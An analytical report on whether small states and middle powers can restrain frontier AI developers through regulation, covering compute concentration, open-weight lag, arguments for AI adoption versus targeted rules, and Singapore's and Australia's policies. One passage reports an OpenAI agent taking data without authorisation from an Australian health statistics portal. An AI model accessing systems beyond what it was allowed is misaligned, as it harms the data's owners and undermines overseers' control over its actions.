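# Whether small states can restrain frontier AI development through regulation

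## Where frontier AI is built, and what restraint by a small state could mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company trains such a model once, at great expense, and people then use it for many tasks, such as writing software and tutoring children. Almost all frontier models are trained by companies in the United States and China, but they affect other countries too. A model that makes hacking easier makes it easier in Estonia and New Zealand, whose governments had no say in how the developer trained or tested it. Such governments and their advisers disagree about whether small states can restrain the developers at all or would do better to spend their effort at home.

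### Who builds the models, and where the chips are

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and their closest Chinese rivals include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that Europe produced three notable models in 2024, compared with forty from the United States and fifteen from China. Counting models understates the gap, because a small model counts as much as a large one. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, added up the estimated computation used to train each model and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Google DeepMind has its head office in Britain, in London, but its owner is American, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, lists its models under the United States.

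Training and running these models takes vast numbers of specialised chips, so the location of the chips is a second indication of which countries are involved in frontier AI. In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a note that the US Federal Reserve published on 6 October 2025, Haag (2025) put 74% of the world's AI capacity in the United States and 14% in China. The remainder is the 12% often cited in this debate as the share outside those two countries. The European Union has 4.8% of the world total, which leaves about 7% for all other countries.

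The number measures only AI supercomputers, the large clusters of chips that matter most for training. The data stop in July 2025 and cover only an estimated 10 to 20% of the capacity that existed. Haag calls the Chinese figures unreliable, and Federal Reserve staff treat them as lower bounds in a later note (2026).

A newer estimate gives the rest of the world a somewhat larger share. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate where AI chips had gone since 2022. It put 72% of the computing power in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% elsewhere. The earlier estimate counted visible clusters and this one counts shipments, so the difference is not evidence that other countries are catching up. Smuggling makes both estimates less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had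 brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of all the computing power there. To the extent that the records miss these chips, the estimates understate China's share and overstate everyone else's.

A country also does not necessarily control the chips on its soil. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations around the world use for AI work. However, a place with a small share of the world's AI computing can still make something the whole industry needs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip,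 according to Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute.

Some powerful models are also released as open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make a model work) and run them outside the developer's control. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found that they trailed closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, compared with 159.4 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later.

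The lag varies with the test. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 benchmarks, estimates eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six on public ones. One would expect this difference if some open models had learned the public tests.

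For a small state, the exact length of the lag matters less than the release of open weights at the end of it. As AISI points out, nobody can withdraw public weights or monitor their use on private machines, and users can strip out the safeguards. So a government that gets a developer to make a closed model safer gains some months, perhaps most of a year, before people can download a model of similar ability without that protection.

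### Small states, middle powers and the European Union

A small state is a country whose market, population and military are too small to shape world affairs alone, such as Singapore, Estonia or New Zealand. A middle power, such as Australia, Canada or South Korea, has real regional or economic weight without being a great power. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on where the boundaries lie, but the difference matters to a developer deciding whether to accept a country's demands. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*, a November 2026 commentary, argues that Australia has leverage because AI companies are counting on wealthy markets like it for future growth. The argument is much weaker for New Zealand, a market a developer could lose without much harm to its business.

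None of these countries hosts a frontier developer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI middle-power" as a jurisdiction that has no such developer, and so cannot regulate at the point where a model is created, but whose market, regional influence or lawmaking gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. This is broader than ordinary usage, and includes Singapore, Kenya and the European Union as well as Canada and Australia. The plainer term "country without a frontier developer" keeps only the first half of the definition, that no such company has its headquarters there. It leaves open whether the country has any leverage, which is the question in dispute.

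Schwab and colleagues determine which countries host a frontier developer using the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, which is more than 10^26 operations in training. France and Canada are the borderline cases because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but fall below the threshold on published estimates as of 30 July 2026.

The computation threshold settles those two cases, but it is a crude test of who is at the frontier. Epoch AI's estimates for two leading Chinese models, 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, also fall below it, and it would be odd to conclude that China has no frontier developers. Capability is a better test. If Mistral or Cohere came as close to the best models as the Chinese companies have, France or Canada would have a frontier developer it could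 regulate directly, however much computation that developer used.

The European Union fits neither category. It has 27 member countries and a single market, and it can pass laws that bind all of them, which puts it in a different class from Canada, let alone Singapore. But it also has no frontier developer by this test. By Haag's figures, private investors put roughly $50 billion into AI in EU countries between 2013 and 2024, compared with more than $470 billion in the United States.

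The European Union has a very large market but no frontier developer, which makes it a useful upper limit on what a small state could achieve through market size. If the EU's market cannot induce American and Chinese developers to change what they do, no small state's market could. Success by the EU would be little evidence about New Zealand, because nobody knows how small a market can be and still matter. The limit also does not apply to leverage from making something the developers need, as Taiwan does. Estonia differs from Singapore and New Zealand because, as an EU member, it votes on EU law and so shares in the Union's leverage.

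### Four meanings of "restrain"

The most ambitious form of restraint is a worldwide halt, in which no company trains a more capable model. A small state cannot achieve this through its own law. If New Zealand banned the training of frontier models, no training would stop, because nobody trains them there. A halt requires the United States and China to take part, either by their own decision or through an agreement that others helped bring about.

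Slowing development is a lesser aim and a harder one to judge. A country might impose costs or delays on a developer that does business there, or refuse land and power for a data centre. But slowing one company may not slow the frontier, because rivals may carry on and the work may move elsewhere. Displacement is the share of an activity that moves abroad when one country forbids it. If displacement is nearly total, the country loses the activity without slowing development.

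A government can also try to change how companies make their models without trying to slow development. It might want them to keep certain material out of the training data, test for dangerous abilities before release, or guard the weights against theft. The next model would then arrive on schedule but be less useful to someone planning an attack.

The most modest aim is to limit how people and companies use AI domestically, and countries without a frontier developer can get results here. Chile's national consumer agency recommended that businesses disclose their use of AI. An expert on Chilean regulation told Schwab and colleagues that industry resisted at first, but that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. This is only one interview, and disclosure is a small demand, but the agency succeeded with a recommendation and needed nothing from Washington or Beijing.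 Its reach was limited, however, because a fraudster running a downloaded model may not have a known name and address, as a shop with a website does.

The claims that small states cannot restrain AI and that they already do may both be right, if the first refers to a worldwide halt and the second to rules for use at home. The hard cases lie between these, where a country tries to affect how, or how quickly, models are built in other countries.

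### Rules on development and rules on deployment

Such restraint can take two main legal forms. A development rule governs how a company trains, tests or secures a model before release. A deployment rule governs how companies sell a finished model in a particular country, or how anyone uses it there.

Sexual imagery of children shows the difference between regulating development and regulating deployment. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model's ability to generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning. A development rule could oblige the developer to clean the data and test the model before sharing it. A deployment rule could punish the person who makes an image, or require a platform to take it down. Punishment works one case at a time, after the model is in circulation, whereas clean data would make the images harder to produce for every user in every country. But even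 the most careful developer cannot foresee every use, so duties after release are still needed.

The same survey found that countries without a frontier developer have mostly written deployment rules. This is because they cannot license or tax the developer and have no laboratory to inspect. The European Union and South Korea have gone further and tied duties to a property of the model itself. European Union law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and places extra duties on its developer, though the developer may argue that its model is an exception. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26, and a model must also pass a state-of-the-art test and a severity test before the duties apply. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train. The estimate is speculative, but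 if it is right, the European presumption applies to GPT-5 and the Korean duties do not.

A rule of this kind has force abroad only if the developer wants something from the country that wrote it, usually customers. A market-access condition is a requirement that a developer must meet before it may offer its model in a country. It can regulate deployment or development, depending on what it requires. Suppose Singapore required every chatbot on sale there to label its output as machine-made. The developer could add the label for users in Singapore and leave the model unchanged, so this would be a deployment rule. Suppose instead that Singapore required proof that independent testers had checked the model for help with biological weapons before its release anywhere. The developer could not comply by changing the product only in Singapore, so the condition would affect development, even though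 Singapore has no authority over a laboratory in California.

The developer could also stay out of the country, and would lose little revenue by doing so if the market is small. Such a condition also binds no one when the model is open-weight and its developer sells nothing in the country. The US government can cut off access too, as it did temporarily in June 2026 when it blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models (Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*).

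### Three positions

Some argue that a country without a frontier developer cannot change what others build, so it should adopt AI and build up its resilience, meaning its capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm done with AI. Others argue that targeted national law can still restrain developers, because they want customers, sites and permits that a country can refuse. Still others, including the Lowy Institute commentary, argue that smaller countries should set their terms together, because a developer can dismiss one country's concerns but would struggle to dismiss those of a bloc.

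## The case for adopting AI and preparing for misuse

In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think tank, argued that AI safety advocates outside the United States and China were working on the wrong problem. He was referring to the funders, researchers and policy organisations that worry about catastrophe from very advanced AI.

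He argues from three premises: these countries cannot change what the developers build, governments and activists who try lose influence in Washington and goodwill at home, and harm from AI reaches the country either way. He concludes that they should focus their efforts at home.

Leicht, writing about middle powers and the European Union, accepts that European law legally only sets conditions for selling in Europe and does not regulate development. But he thinks this makes no practical difference when the market is vital to a developer and a separate model for it would cost too much. By the same reasoning, a condition set by New Zealand would not change development at all.

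### Why foreign rules worked once

Leicht accepts that foreign regulation has worked, but only while few politicians were paying attention. Mid-level officials agreed on the substance, companies built their compliance systems around the new rules, and by the time anyone powerful objected, the rules were hard to undo. His example is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. He thinks the method works best the first time, because opposition to each later law forms earlier, before companies have had time to adapt.

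Leicht says two things have changed since then. Governments now see AI as important to their economies and security, and hesitate to leave it to technical officials. The US government also watches closely which foreign governments regulate American technology companies, and European governments fear retaliation. A developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the US administration for help, so Leicht expects enforcement to weaken as soon as it begins to hurt developers. He doubts that a Democratic administration would be much more welcoming of such rules. He has even less hope for the United Nations, which cannot make a major power do anything against its will.

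The mechanism is plausible, but Leicht supports it with very few cases. The privacy law took hold and the EU's AI Act has been delayed repeatedly, but the two laws differ in many ways besides the attention they attracted. He also calls the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice a very effective tool. His doubt is about what will happen when a developer refuses to comply, and in January 2026 that was still a prediction.

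### What trying costs

Leicht reports that American advocates of AI safety often have to answer the charge that it is a European import. He blames organisations in the movement for announcing that they were using foreign laws and treaties to constrain the United States, which provoked politicians who might have let a quieter measure pass.

The damage at home is different, because safety advocates ask a government to use its scarce leverage over Washington for rules that benefit the whole world, at a time when many leaders regret earlier attempts to export their values through legislation. Leicht adds that advocates have been slow to support European data centres and models because they fear adding another competitor to the race. He thinks this makes them look indifferent to their own countries' interests, and makes officials less likely to listen to them on subjects they know better than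 most officials do. He thinks a proposal by Conjecture and ControlAI for joint coercion by middle powers accurately describes what a halt would take, but would be impossible to win support for.

These claims rest mostly on Leicht's own knowledge of the field, and they mainly concern a movement with few staff, limited money and a single reputation. A government can fund a cyber defence agency and write a rule for developers in the same year, but it cannot use the same favour in Washington twice. It therefore faces the trade-off only where the rule provokes the United States. The trade-off may be more severe for a small state, which has fewer favours to call in and fewer officials who understand AI.

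### Harms that arrive anyway

The most direct of Leicht's four reasons for working on deployment is misuse. He says criminals will see the people of rich middle powers as targets for exploitation, terrorism and blackmail, and governments that have given AI little attention may be late with their defences. He argues that European officials cannot regulate the models, but he sees an advantage in this. If officials in Washington become worried about misuse, they may try regulation, while those in Europe would have to pay for defences instead. He would like them to fund technology that helps defenders more than attackers, and sees European rearmament as an opportunity to do it.

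His economic reason is that if AI puts Americans out of work, the US government can tax the companies that profit and redistribute the money. If it puts Germans out of work, much of the revenue goes to American companies, and the German government can do little about it. He writes that people joke about "Europoors" when growth rates differ by 3%, but that a difference of 10% or more would be existential.

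Leicht also fears that an uneven spread of AI could lead to war, because a state may attack when it thinks it has a temporary advantage or is losing its chance to compete. Short of war, countries that are important to the chip supply chain might become desperate enough to try to halt AI development. He says these countries have leverage, though he thinks using it would be economic suicide. This is in tension with his claim that middle powers cannot affect development. For the few countries that supply something essential, he must mean that using their leverage would do too much damage to their own economies.

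The last reason, which follows from the others, is that governments need advisers who take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and few people outside the safety movement do. Leicht wants advocates to help write national AI strategies even if this makes governments less interested in safety regulation.

The premise that harm arrives anyway is easy to accept for attacks, but it does not cover harm from a country's own use of AI. A country could ban every chatbot and still face hackers and fraudsters who run downloaded models abroad. Leicht's later essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (2026) extends the premise to trade, arguing that companies abroad that use AI well will sell more cheaply and put pressure on exporters everywhere. But if a welfare agency's software wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the harm happens only because the agency chose to use the software. Adoption brings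 in risks of this sort, and the country's own deployment rules can reduce them.

### Rules for use and rules for the frontier

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) separates these two kinds of rule for an American audience. Steven Koonin is a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published his paper in June. He thinks governments can regulate the use of AI in hiring, lending, medicine and policing, as they already do. But he thinks no country can control frontier AI development through its own rules, and that a comprehensive treaty would fail too.

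He gives three reasons:

- **Verification.** Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and count stocks of uranium. A training run looks from outside like any other large computing job, and anyone who has the finished weights can copy them in seconds.
- **Self-interest.** States keep agreements that cost them little and abandon those that cost a lot. AI brings military as well as economic advantages, so the temptation to cheat would grow as the models improved.
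- **Benefits.** Giving up nuclear weapons cost most countries little that their citizens would miss. Restraint in AI would mean giving up better diagnosis, new medicines and more accurate weather forecasts, so doctors and farmers would oppose it along with the technology companies.

Koonin exaggerates how easy it is to develop AI at the frontier. He writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough, and that a bedroom can serve as a laboratory. That may be true of small models, but Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a newcomer would need about three million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power to reach the frontier.

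Koonin and Leicht therefore give similar advice, though they describe the industry in nearly opposite ways. Koonin thinks development is too dispersed for any government to control, while Leicht thinks it is concentrated in two countries that will not take instructions from others. A law passed by New Zealand alone would fail in either case. But the figures on chip ownership support Leicht's description, and if he is right, an agreement between the United States and China could cover almost all frontier training. The main difficulty would be persuading the two governments to agree, since inspectors could visit the large data centres where the training takes place.

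Koonin would still seek narrow international agreements on matters such as AI-assisted design of biological weapons and attacks on nuclear command systems, where the harm is severe and the legitimate uses are few. His model is synthetic DNA screening, in which suppliers check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Only some of his other recommendations are useful to a small state. Estonia can follow his advice to protect its power grid and learn to detect AI-enabled attacks, but not his advice to maintain leadership in frontier AI, which it does not have.

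### Adoption as a national strategy

In *The Race Worth Winning* (February 2026), Leicht and Dean Ball, who has advised the White House on AI, turn the advice into a positive programme. They argue that middle powers have lost the race to build frontier models but can still compete, and even lead, in fitting those models into their governments and economies.

*The Race Worth Winning* acknowledges that this is hard. A government would have to secure lasting access to models it does not own, reorganise its public services around them, and find a part of the AI economy where its companies are hard to replace. It would also have to support its citizens while income moves from wages to capital, and from its own economy to the countries where companies build AI. The paper predicts that the countries that fail will be those that take half measures, close their borders to AI, or wait for a home-grown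 solution that never comes.

Singapore has adopted much of this programme. In *Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*, the AI chapter of the budget speech of 12 February 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore's "advantage does not lie in building the largest frontier models" and that it would instead deploy AI effectively, responsibly and at speed. He announced national "missions" in manufacturing, transport and communications, finance and healthcare, and a National AI Council that he would chair. Companies can deduct four times what they spend on AI from their taxable income, up to a cap. People who take selected courses get six months of free access to premium AI tools. Retraining starts with accountants and lawyers.

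Teo (2026) added in May, in *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at ATxSummit 2026*, that the government would help 10,000 small and medium-sized companies use AI, and that the four chosen sectors make up more than 40% of the economy. Singapore has chosen to stay out of the frontier race, but it builds smaller open-source models that reflect the region, SEA-LION and MERaLiON.

Singapore has combined fast deployment of AI with rules. Wong promised clear domestic rules, and Teo said governance was necessary for success because people must be able to trust the AI the country uses. Her government has published guidance on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and works with leading safety researchers on a shared list of research priorities. None of these measures sets conditions on market access, so they are not the pressure that Leicht warns against. Singapore's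 example shows that a small state can pursue AI adoption and take part in international safety work at the same time.

Other small states would find parts of the strategy hard to copy. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary by Pong Soon Wu, lists more than 70 data centres, more than 25 undersea cables and billions of dollars of investment by Google and Amazon in Singapore. Pong argues that anyone who coerces a small state with such ties has more to lose. Teo acknowledged that Singapore's home market might not attract much attention by itself, and that companies come for its international connections and its record with new technology. New Zealand is not a comparable hub. Estonia's approach may be easier to copy, because it has built AI into cyber defences that it needs whether or not foreign companies invest there.

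### What adoption has yielded so far

How much a country loses by adopting AI slowly depends on how much other countries gain from it. *Firm Data on AI*, a February 2026 working paper by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary by the paper's publisher, the US National Bureau of Economic Research. But nine in ten executives said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, though for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

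The executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years, raising productivity at their firms by 1.4% (just under half a percent a year), increasing output by 0.8% and cutting employment by 0.7%. Employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

These numbers are far from the growth gaps of 10% or more that worry Leicht. But they are executives' impressions, collected between November 2025 and January 2026, before much stronger models came out later that year. This makes them a poor guide to what AI can now do. They are better evidence of how slowly companies change, and Wong's speech suggests why. To get the full benefit, he said, a company has to organise its data, rebuild its systems, redesign jobs and retrain its workers, and even large multinationals struggle with this.

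The slow gains from AI can support either waiting or starting early. If most firms have gained little so far, a country that waited has missed little. But if reorganising work around AI takes years, a country that starts late cannot catch up simply by buying subscriptions. The case for starting early is therefore stronger for slow work, such as putting hospital records in order, than for buying this year's model.

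Supporters of adoption turn to history for evidence of larger effects. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) notes that most countries were poor in 1800, and that by 1900 people in the industrialised ones had much higher incomes and lived longer. The agency fears that AI could divide the world in the same way. This precedent is a good reason not to ignore a general-purpose technology for a century, but it does not show how much a country would lose by waiting two years.

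### From "cannot halt" to "should embrace"

If a small state cannot stop frontier development, it should not spend much on trying, and it should prepare for attacks that use AI. But that inability is not a reason to adopt AI quickly at home. A country that cannot stop others from making cigarettes can still tax them, restrict them and discourage smoking.

A government has at least three alternatives to embracing AI. It can decline to use AI for some purposes, such as deciding asylum claims. It can wait while other countries discover which uses work. Or it can adopt AI selectively, using it in cyber defences and hospitals but not in primary schools. A country that cannot halt AI development may also still be able to affect how developers test and secure their models. Leicht denies that too, but for a different reason: the US government would prevent enforcement.

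In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues against opting out. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI will keep improving, that American developers will take most of the profits and that the technology will transform the economy. A country that shut out American AI might feel vindicated at first, he writes, while other countries suffered the disruption. Later, without the best tools, its companies could not match foreign prices. The government would protect them with trade barriers, which it would have to extend to more and more of the economy. South Korea and Taiwan sheltered their industries and then returned successfully to world markets, but they were growing faster than their competitors at the time. An ageing middle power would be further behind when it returned than when it left.

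The isolated country might still grow richer in absolute terms, but Leicht fears it would lose influence and eventually security, like an eighteenth-century navy that had perfected its sailing ships and then met steamships. His *Import Imperatives*, from February 2026, makes the military argument that attackers will have AI close to the frontier, so a country that defends itself with much weaker AI puts itself at an unacceptable disadvantage.

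Leicht's argument is strong against walling off a whole economy or refusing AI for national defence, but weaker against selective adoption. A ministry that keeps AI out of asylum decisions doesn't raise any exporter's costs. A hospital that waits a year for better evidence may deprive its patients of a year of benefits, but it has no foreign rival to fall behind. Leicht's reasoning about competition applies to banks, manufacturers and cyber defence, and a selective country could adopt AI there first.

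Leicht, the leading advocate of adoption, conceded in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that falling behind would not be catastrophic in the near term. He said a research lead of a few months may matter little if a new product takes two years to leave the factory anyway. But he expects small leads to compound once AI speeds up manufacturing as well. He also wants governments to screen foreign takeovers, in case American investors buy factories before the owners understand how valuable AI will make them.

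He also accepts that fast adoption would hurt some workers. He advises governments to compensate them and to make labour markets more flexible, so that people move to tasks that AI does badly. He admits that wage guarantees would not satisfy a 23-year-old programmer who wanted a career. But he thinks that if governments protected existing jobs instead, unemployment would stay low for a year or two and then jump when uncompetitive firms collapsed. That forecast is about much more capable AI than the firm survey covered, and governments may reasonably want to see signs of it before they weaken job protection.

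Delay also does less harm while good open-weight models are available, since a country that waits can later download a model a few months behind the best. Leicht doubts that this will last, because developers that follow the frontier learn by studying the leading models, and they will learn less as American companies restrict access and pull ahead in computing power. So far the gap has not widened as he fears, and AISI's July figures show it narrowing for hacking. For now, a small state has a strong reason to adopt AI quickly in its defences and in industries exposed to foreign competition, and much less reason to hurry elsewhere.

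### Relying on imported models, or building one

Under this plan, countries that adopt AI would depend on foreign suppliers. Leicht warned in February that a supplier might raise its prices, ration access when computing power ran short or cut a country off entirely. Countries cannot stockpile AI for such an emergency as they can oil. He recommended contracts with several suppliers, secure data centres for sensitive government work and a weaker allied developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback. He still advised countries to import frontier models, and thought they were very unlikely to succeed in building their own.

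The danger soon became less theoretical. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of organisations, at first all in the United States, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to widen access. In June, the government used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that American users had lost Fable as well, so the episode was not discrimination against allies. But he wrote in *The Moonshot* that same month that the government had cut off its allies without seriously considering the effect on them. Teo had already warned in May that reduced access would put small countries like Singapore at a disadvantage.

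Leicht's preferred remedy is a trade in which a country hosts data centres for an American developer in return for a promise of the same models that American customers get. The developer would then have a reason to lobby Washington on the country's behalf. No existing agreement contained such a promise when he gave the interview in June. He suggested that a gigawatt of capacity within one or two years would be a good basis for a deal. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and many small states would struggle to supply it.

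*The Moonshot* sets out the alternative, in which allied democracies build a frontier model together. The core members would be the European Union, Canada and Australia, with Britain, Japan and South Korea welcome to join. Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres would take $275 to $300 billion and staff about $65 billion. Another $80 billion would go on measures to keep the support of voters and industries, such as electricity subsidies. He calls these measures, in effect, a package of bribes. He says his figures could be far off, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

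*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), a proposal from Oxford, had already urged mid-sized economies to pool their resources and develop AI jointly. By its count, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. The count is far from complete, but it gives an idea of how far behind such a project would start.

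Leicht does not expect it to happen. He told 80,000 Hours that he was not yet "sold" on it and would first try trading data centres for access. He also dismisses cheaper versions, because a country that has lost access to the frontier gains little from a second-rate model, and one that still has access can import something better. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to the essay, guywj admired its honesty about the cost but warned that the essay could become a case for doing nothing.

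The proposal could also help middle powers restrain AI development. Leicht had written in January that they might affect development again if they first became strong. A coalition with its own frontier developer could decide how that developer trained and tested its models, and would have more to offer Washington and Beijing in a negotiation. The developer would also be another competitor in the race, which is why some safety advocates have hesitated to support European models. Small states would have only a limited say in the project. Estonia would take part through the European Union, while New Zealand, like Norway and Switzerland, is in the plan as a country to which the coalition might offer cooperation.

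## The case for targeted national regulation

Supporters of targeted regulation agree with Leicht that a country without a frontier developer cannot halt frontier AI, but they think it can still restrain developers. Its government decides who may sell AI on its territory, which products its agencies buy, what may connect to its health records and payment systems, and whether anyone may build a data centre. A developer that wants to sell, connect or build there may accept conditions in return.

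The Lowy Institute commentary argues that Australia can set terms for AI companies based overseas, as it did for social media companies. Local governments can add their own requirements when they grant zoning and building permits for data centres.

Advocates of adoption do not object to rules on how a hospital or a bank uses AI. The disagreement is about whether a government's domestic authority gives it any influence over the developer.

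### Regulating the companies that use the models

*Global AI Governance*, a December 2024 essay by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer on a University of Oxford law blog, makes the most optimistic case for small jurisdictions. It distinguishes developer states, where companies build the underlying models, from deployer states, where businesses adapt those models for particular uses. Almost every country is only a deployer state. The essay argues that such a country can enforce its rules on deployment, even if it has never managed to enforce its rules on the big internet platforms.

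A small state can more easily enforce rules on local companies that build AI models into their products than on frontier developers, which are few and mostly abroad. Fitting a model into a product is much like ordinary software development, so Hacker and colleagues expected many companies to do it, including small local ones. If a local company that sells software to clinics breaks the rules, the government can fine it without asking another country for help.

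They also expected competition to make enforcement easier. A company that has paid to follow the rules has a reason to act against a rival that has not, so a government can leave some enforcement to private lawsuits. Businesses that build on a model would also want its developer regulated, because they would get a better-tested product and could share the liability when something went wrong. Regulators could hire and keep technical experts more easily if they were not bidding against a few very rich companies.

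All this depends on a market with many competing deployers, which is why the essay advises governments to prevent concentration before anything else. Hacker and colleagues admit that the advantages largely disappear when a government tries to regulate model developers. They think regulating developers is worth trying, but put more hope in coalitions of countries that shape international technical standards.

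Governments have since written the kind of rules the essay recommends. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, prohibitions cover uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as they cover capabilities. It is harder to tell whether these rules are as easy to enforce as the essay predicted, because a survey of legal texts does not measure compliance.

An incident in Australia in 2026 exposed a gap in the case for targeted national regulation. On 18 June an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public-facing portal linked to the country's universal health insurance. OpenAI told the government in September (Associated Press, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government*, 2026). No Australian business had deployed the agent, so there was no local company to fine. OpenAI has since added monitoring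 that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet improperly (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026). This suggests that the agent was still in training when it reached the portal. If so, even a perfectly enforced Australian rule on deployment would have come too late.

### Australia's change of course

Australia, a middle power, decided against general binding rules for AI in 2025, when its government dropped a plan for ten mandatory guardrails, according to the Australian news site Region (2026). In its National AI Plan that December, the government promised targeted laws where particular harms required them.

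The first reversal came in July 2026, before the public knew about the breach, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI and set up an Office of AI in his department to draft them. The standards mainly concern the terms on which companies may build and train in Australia. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page lists energy and water requirements for large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. Until then, the government had only non-binding expectations for data centres, according to the law firm Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points*.

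Disclosure of the breach in September turned attention to the models themselves. On 10 November Albanese announced safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and a regulator to enforce them. Under the plan, a company would have to:

- let independent evaluators test its models;
- maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
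- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions;
- keep disclosing its safety and security framework.

This summary combines reports from Xinhua (*Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026), the Associated Press, and White (*Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP).

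Every frontier AI company would have to meet these duties to operate in Australia. Several of the duties would also regulate how models are developed, because a company cannot secure a model during training for its Australian customers alone.

How far the law extends will depend on two terms. The first is "frontier AI", which the government's documents reserve for the most advanced models of the day, according to Associated Press. Unlike the European and South Korean thresholds, this definition contains no figure for computing power, so it can stay current as the technology advances, but a company just behind the leaders may not know whether it is covered. The second term is "operate in Australia". A company with an office and paying customers in Sydney clearly does, but it is much less clear whether a Chinese developer does if Australians download open weights it has posted on a website.

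None of the November plan is law. The government has promised significant financial penalties without giving amounts. When it announced the plan, it had set no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The same day, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of AI cyber breaches, but several are only to consider measures such as mandatory incident reporting or criminal penalties for the worst violations. The review creates no duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

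Australia had several other measures under way at the same time, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

| Measure | Main content | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI duties and regulator | Evaluation, security, risk management, incident reports | Announced; no date for a bill |
| Rapid review of AI cyber breaches | 18 recommendations, including possible reporting duties | Accepted; no legal force |
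| Australian Standards for AI | Data centres, energy, water, copyright | In preparation; bill expected in early 2027 |
| Digital Duty of Care Bill | Risk assessments, protection of children, complaints about online services | Before Parliament |
| Parliamentary committee's proposals | Conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia | Recommendations only |

The Digital Duty of Care Bill had advanced furthest. The House of Representatives had already amended it when the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee published its report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), in November. The bill is an online safety law that mainly covers harmful material and the protection of children, and it would do little about an agent that breaks into a statistics portal, although the government describes it as making AI companies build in safety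 by design.

The parliamentary committee's proposals may matter more than their status suggests. In October it advised the government to let companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them. Its final report in November also backed frontier training in Australia, subject to conditions, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. If an American company trained a frontier model in an Australian data centre, Australia would have legal authority over the training, which countries without a frontier developer normally lack. The company could avoid the condition by training elsewhere, so Australia's leverage depends on how much the company values the Australian site.

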